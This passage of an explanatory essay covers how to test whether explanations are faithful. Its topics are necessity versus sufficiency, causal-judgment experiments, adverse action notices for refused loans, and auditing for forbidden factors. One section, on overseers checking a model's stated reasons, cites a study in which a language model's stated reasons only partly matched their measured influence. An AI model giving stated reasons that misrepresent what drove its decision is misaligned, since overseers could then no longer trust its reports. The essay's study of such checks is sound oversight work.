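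| Candidate cause | Outcome needs both causes | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Billy follows the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Likely event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

If people cared only about necessity, every rating in the right-hand column should be very low. If they cared only about sufficiency, that column should be the higher one in every row. Icard and colleagues propose that people weigh the two:

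causal strength = P(cause absent) × necessity + P(cause present) × sufficiency

The probabilities describe how readily people imagine the situation with or without the cause. People easily imagine an unusual cause being absent, so the formula gives more weight to its necessity. An ordinary cause stays in the imagined situation, so its sufficiency gets more weight. When either cause alone is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength equals P(cause present). The formula therefore predicts lower ratings for unusual causes in the right-hand column.

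Other formulas fit such data too. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose that people judge how strongly the cause and the outcome correlate across imagined alternatives. They found that earlier studies did little to distinguish their theory from its rivals, but four new experiments favoured theirs. Gerstenberg et al., in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, model judgements about colliding objects and also consider whether the cause affected how the outcome came about.

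In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (2025), O'Neill, Henne and colleagues used a story in which Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter bumps into Jack, who was about to catch it. Both actions were necessary for the spill, so necessity alone cannot explain why participants rated Mike's part at 0.80 and Peter's at 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a version where Peter pushed Jack on purpose and Jack could easily have caught the bottle, the ratings were 0.69 for Mike and 0.60 for Peter. Icard and colleagues' formula and the correlation theory each accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in the judgements.

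Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas argue in *Plural causes*, based on two experiments, that people judge a pair of causes as a unit and don't simply combine their judgments of each cause. This gives some support for telling Ben about pairs of conditions instead of four separate facts.

None of these experiments can establish which criterion makes an explanation faithful. The participants already knew how the outcome came about and only had to choose which cause to stress. An explanation that matches their preferences will sound natural and therefore plausible, but that doesn't make it faithful.

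### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to justify a criterion for a particular use. They break a faithfulness test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form, four of which are:

| Measure | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combined by |
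|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large fall in the model's score | Mean |
| Sufficiency score | The rationale alone | A small fall | Mean |
| Infidelity | Inputs with random alterations | A fall close to the one the importance scores predict | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random groups of features replaced | Larger falls for groups with higher total importance | Correlation |

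These eight measures all check an explanation against the model's outputs, but under different interpretations of what the explanation claims, so two of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders without any measurement error. Measures can also disagree because researchers have different ideas of what faithfulness is, or because they estimate the same quantity with different errors, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither explains the disagreement among these eight.

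A tester can justify each choice by the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it. The framework covers only importance scores and rationales. Because it compares only outputs, it cannot distinguish a lender's program that checks both grounds from one that stops after the first. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the program's internal steps disagrees with Shanklin and colleagues about what faithfulness is, and no choice of comparisons will settle that disagreement.

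### The principal reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to adverse action notices, the letters in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official interpretation they quote requires the reasons to be accurate and forbids the lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose its own method of selecting reasons.

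The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to let applicants see where they fell short and correct any mistakes in their records. In 2025 the federal regulator withdrew its guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty did not change.

The case study concerns a procedure by researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank that later applied to patent it. The procedure compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

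The choice of reference profile depends partly on the setting. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with a person who only just qualifies. One of the official example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and applicants can also learn from this comparison how far they fell short. The bank's researchers allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. A notice based on that profile could name a factor on which the applicant was no worse than many people the lender approves.

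The setting does not decide how to treat factors that work together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 points to the risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit checks add 2.5, whatever else is in the application. Shanklin and colleagues also mention penalties that apply if either of two factors is present. The table gives each factor's effect under both rules, with a penalty of 4 points in each case:

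| Factor | Shapley share, either rule | Fall if corrected alone: penalty needs both | Fall if corrected alone: either is enough | Rise if present alone: penalty needs both | Rise if present alone: either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

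If a notice had room for two reasons and they were chosen by Shapley share, it would list late payments and credit checks. When the penalty requires both credit history and utilisation, that list omits the two corrections that would help most, and an applicant whose utilisation was recorded wrongly would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them solves this problem, but it gives credit history and utilisation no weight when either is enough for the penalty. Ranking factors by their effect when present alone gives these two no weight when the penalty requires both.

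Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are a reason not to use the Shapley ranking but do not provide a rule to replace it. They leave the other two choices, the favourable response and the way of combining results, for future work. A lender could avoid part of the problem by stating which factors worked together, although the official interpretation does not require this.

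### Matching the test to the user

A refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs the removal test, applied to sets of conditions. It gives Ben four pairs of changes that would each get him the loan. He cannot undo a default, but he can ask for a smaller loan and wait until his credit history is longer. The retention test would lead him to change his income and loan size, which would not be enough.

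Changing one thing in a person's life can lead to other changes, which editing a single entry on a form does not capture. Watson and colleagues give the example of a 23-year-old man from the German credit data. When they let every feature vary independently, one option for reversing the decision was to be 65 and own a home. When they assumed a causal structure in which changing one feature affects others, the options included being 24. They also included being female, so someone has to remove changes that the applicant cannot make or that the lender is not allowed to consider.

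A developer looking for a spurious feature needs the retention test, because it shows whether the feature can produce the output when it shouldn't. Suppose a model has learned to classify any review that mentions a certain director as positive. Deleting the director's name from an enthusiastic review doesn't change the prediction, because the praise is enough to make it positive. The removal test would therefore lead the developer to dismiss a feature that will cause errors on other reviews. Keeping only the name, or adding it to hostile reviews, would reveal the problem.

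*Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) applies the same idea to three classifiers of abusive or toxic language. It tests the concept of describing a protected group with negative emotion words. Such a description is relevant to abuse but does not establish it, since the context may be harmless, so a classifier that treats it as sufficient has learned a false rule. The removal test can reveal a different fault. Balkır and colleagues treat low necessity of the targeted group's name as a sign that a classifier relies too much on the context.

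An overseer who reads a model's stated reasons usually wants to know whether they account for the decision. The retention test answers this if the overseer keeps all the stated reasons together. Suppose a prompt contains a jailbreak attempt and a request for illegal advice, either of which alone would get the highest risk rating, and the model names only the jailbreak attempt. Deleting the jailbreak attempt leaves the rating unchanged, so an overseer who relied on the removal test would wrongly conclude that the model had invented its reason. The unchanged rating does show, however, that something the model did not name is also enough for that rating.

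The choice of test can also change how reliable a model's explanations seem. Pawar and colleagues compared the order in which Claude Sonnet 5 listed its reasons with each reason's measured influence. For necessity, the correlations were almost the same when it recommended financial advisors (0.571) and when it rated prompts (0.573). For sufficiency, the correlation was 0.273 for advisors and 0.698 for prompts. An overseer who measured only necessity would have trusted the two sets of explanations equally.

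An auditor asking whether a forbidden factor played any part has the hardest task. Suppose the lender's second ground were "recent default and unmarried" instead of "recent default and short credit history", and Ben is unmarried. His letter still mentions only his income and loan. That reason passes the retention test, so the auditor might accept it as complete. Testing marital status by itself would not reveal its role. Keeping only "unmarried" would not lead to a refusal, because the second ground also requires the default. Changing only his marital status would not reverse the refusal, because his income and loan are enough to justify it under the lender's rules.

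The auditor first has to remove the other ground for refusing Ben. When Ben has an adequate income and requests a modest loan, the model refuses him if he is unmarried and approves him if he is married, which proves that it uses marital status. The general method is to change the forbidden factor in many different applications, especially ones with no other ground for refusal. A single reversed decision shows that the factor matters, if the model gives the same answer on every run. If no decision is reversed, the evidence that the model ignores the factor is only as convincing as the range of applications the auditor tried.

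### What to report

Anyone reading the result of a faithfulness test needs to know the choices behind it. For Ben's original letter, under the original lending rule, a report could contain the following, if his application has ten entries and the other six are irrelevant:

| Item | Entry for Ben's letter |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | His low income and large loan were enough for the refusal |
| Single reasons or sets | The two conditions as a set; each one alone fails both tests |
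| Replacement | An adequate income, a modest loan, a clean record and a long credit history |
| Both scores | Retention: still refused in 1 of 1 runs. Removal: decision changed in 0 of 1 runs |
| Random baseline | Of the 45 possible pairs of entries, 2 pass the retention test and 4 pass the removal test |
| Check for redundancy | Still refused without the default and short history; approved without all four conditions |

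The claim comes first because it determines which score is used to judge whether the letter is faithful. The other score still belongs in the report, and here it shows that the letter, though correct about one ground, will mislead Ben if he uses it as advice. The baseline shows that a pair chosen at random would rarely have passed, and the redundancy check shows why the removal test failed.

One run per edit is enough for a fixed lending rule. For a language model, the tester should also report the number of runs, how often the answer changes when nobody edits the input, and how they combined the results. If the tester cannot remove the rival cause, they should enter "unknown" for redundancy.
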